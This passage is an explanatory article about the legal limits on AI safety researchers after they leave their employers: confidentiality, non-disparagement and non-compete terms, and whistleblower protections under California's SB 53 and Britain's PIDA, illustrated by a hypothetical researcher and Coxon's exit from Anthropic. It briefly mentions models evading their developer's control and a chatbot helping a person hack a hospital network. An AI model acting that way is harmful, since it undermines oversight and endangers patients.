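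The participants were doctors judging hypothetical drugs, so readers of AI safety research may behave differently. But if those readers discount company research similarly, they could trust a careful study Mara did at a company less than a mediocre university study.

Ties to funders can have the same effect. Supporters of faster AI development portrayed Coxon's exit as part of a coordinated plot for regulation that would favour the biggest companies. They could point out that nonprofit researchers had quickly spread his statements, and that some of their organisations had funders connected to effective altruism, a movement that takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously. Coxon told the Hindustan Times that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. Either account could explain why his statements spread so quickly. Only evidence about what happened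 before he decided to leave could show that someone had planned his exit.

Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation, so he could at least argue that he had given something up. That answers the suspicion that he was exaggerating AI's power to profit from Anthropic's shares, but it doesn't make his forecasts more accurate.

### What still binds a researcher after she leaves

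Leaving her company doesn't give Mara the right to publish the paper it blocked. Her duty of confidentiality normally continues, and the company probably owns the draft and the data. She can repeat the experiment on a public chatbot at her next job, as she did earlier, but she must be careful not to use confidential information from her old one. If the original experiment took two years because only one of 50 methods worked, her old company may object to her trying that method first.

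Confidentiality also affects job interviews. Mara can say she tested how useful chatbots are to hackers. But if an interviewer asks which tests worked, an honest answer may break her contract, and a vague one may make it sound as if she did very little.

A confidentiality clause would stop Mara from revealing the failure rate her company kept private, but she could still say publicly that its review process was slow and unfair. A broad non-disparagement clause could forbid that criticism too, even though it is an opinion and reveals no secret.

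In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to accept lifelong non-disparagement terms or risk losing their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign, though he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, and it released former employees from the non-disparagement terms unless those terms bound both sides. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to the shares.

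The release let former employees criticise OpenAI, but it didn't end their duty of confidentiality. A former employee could now say that OpenAI had treated safety carelessly, but she still couldn't publish an internal safety study to prove it, so readers might have to choose between her word and the company's.

Non-compete terms can delay some researchers' next jobs. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind has used terms of up to 12 months for some British staff. DeepMind pays them while they wait. Google said it used such terms selectively to protect its legitimate interests. English courts will enforce a non-compete clause only if it goes no further than is reasonably necessary to protect such interests, while California refuses to enforce almost all non-compete clauses against employees.

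A paid year without work can damage a researcher's reputation because the field moves so fast. If Mara's unpublished work concerns a current model and she can't join a competitor for 12 months, the company may have replaced the model by the time she starts her next job. Depending on how the clause defines a competitor, she may be able to spend the year at a university or nonprofit. There she could publish new work, but she still couldn't publish what she did at the company.

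Some former government researchers must submit their writing for review for the rest of their lives. Former company staff don't usually have to show their old employer everything they write, but they have to decide for themselves what is confidential and risk getting it wrong. Cautious people may therefore leave out things they were free to say.

### What whistleblower laws protect

Whistleblower laws limit an employer's power to punish people who report certain kinds of danger or wrongdoing. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets rules for companies that train frontier models. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company can't use a contract to stop them from making a protected report, and can't retaliate against them for making one.

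SB 53 covers only reports made to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It doesn't cover a social media post or a conference paper. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and update the employee monthly on their response.

The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated this law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, a cyberattack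 that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.

Mara's discovery may fall outside this definition. Her chatbot helps a person break into a hospital's network, so a human directs the attack. An attack on one hospital might also do less damage than the law requires. She could warn her managers, but SB 53 might not protect her if they fired her for it. California's broader whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations of other laws, but she would need reason to believe the company had broken one.

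Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 can protect a worker who tells the press about certain problems, such as a danger to someone's health or safety. She must reasonably believe that what she says is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must usually have reported the problem already or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. Going to the press must also be reasonable in the circumstances. The Act might protect Mara if her company ignored a serious danger to hospitals, but not if she just wanted other scientists to see a useful result.

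News reports often called Coxon a whistleblower, but he rejected the label because he had revealed no company secrets. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but worried about what competition would make it do later. SB 53 would have been little use to him. It is doubtful that the law covered him at all, because he posted his warning to the public and had worked on safety for only a week. He didn't need a whistleblower law to express an opinion after resigning, as long as he kept Anthropic's information confidential.

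Employees' protected reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records rules. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports, but only with anonymous, combined information. If Mara reported a dangerous model to the attorney general, the state might make her company fix it. She still couldn't list the discovery on her CV, and the professor reading her next job application would see the same gap.
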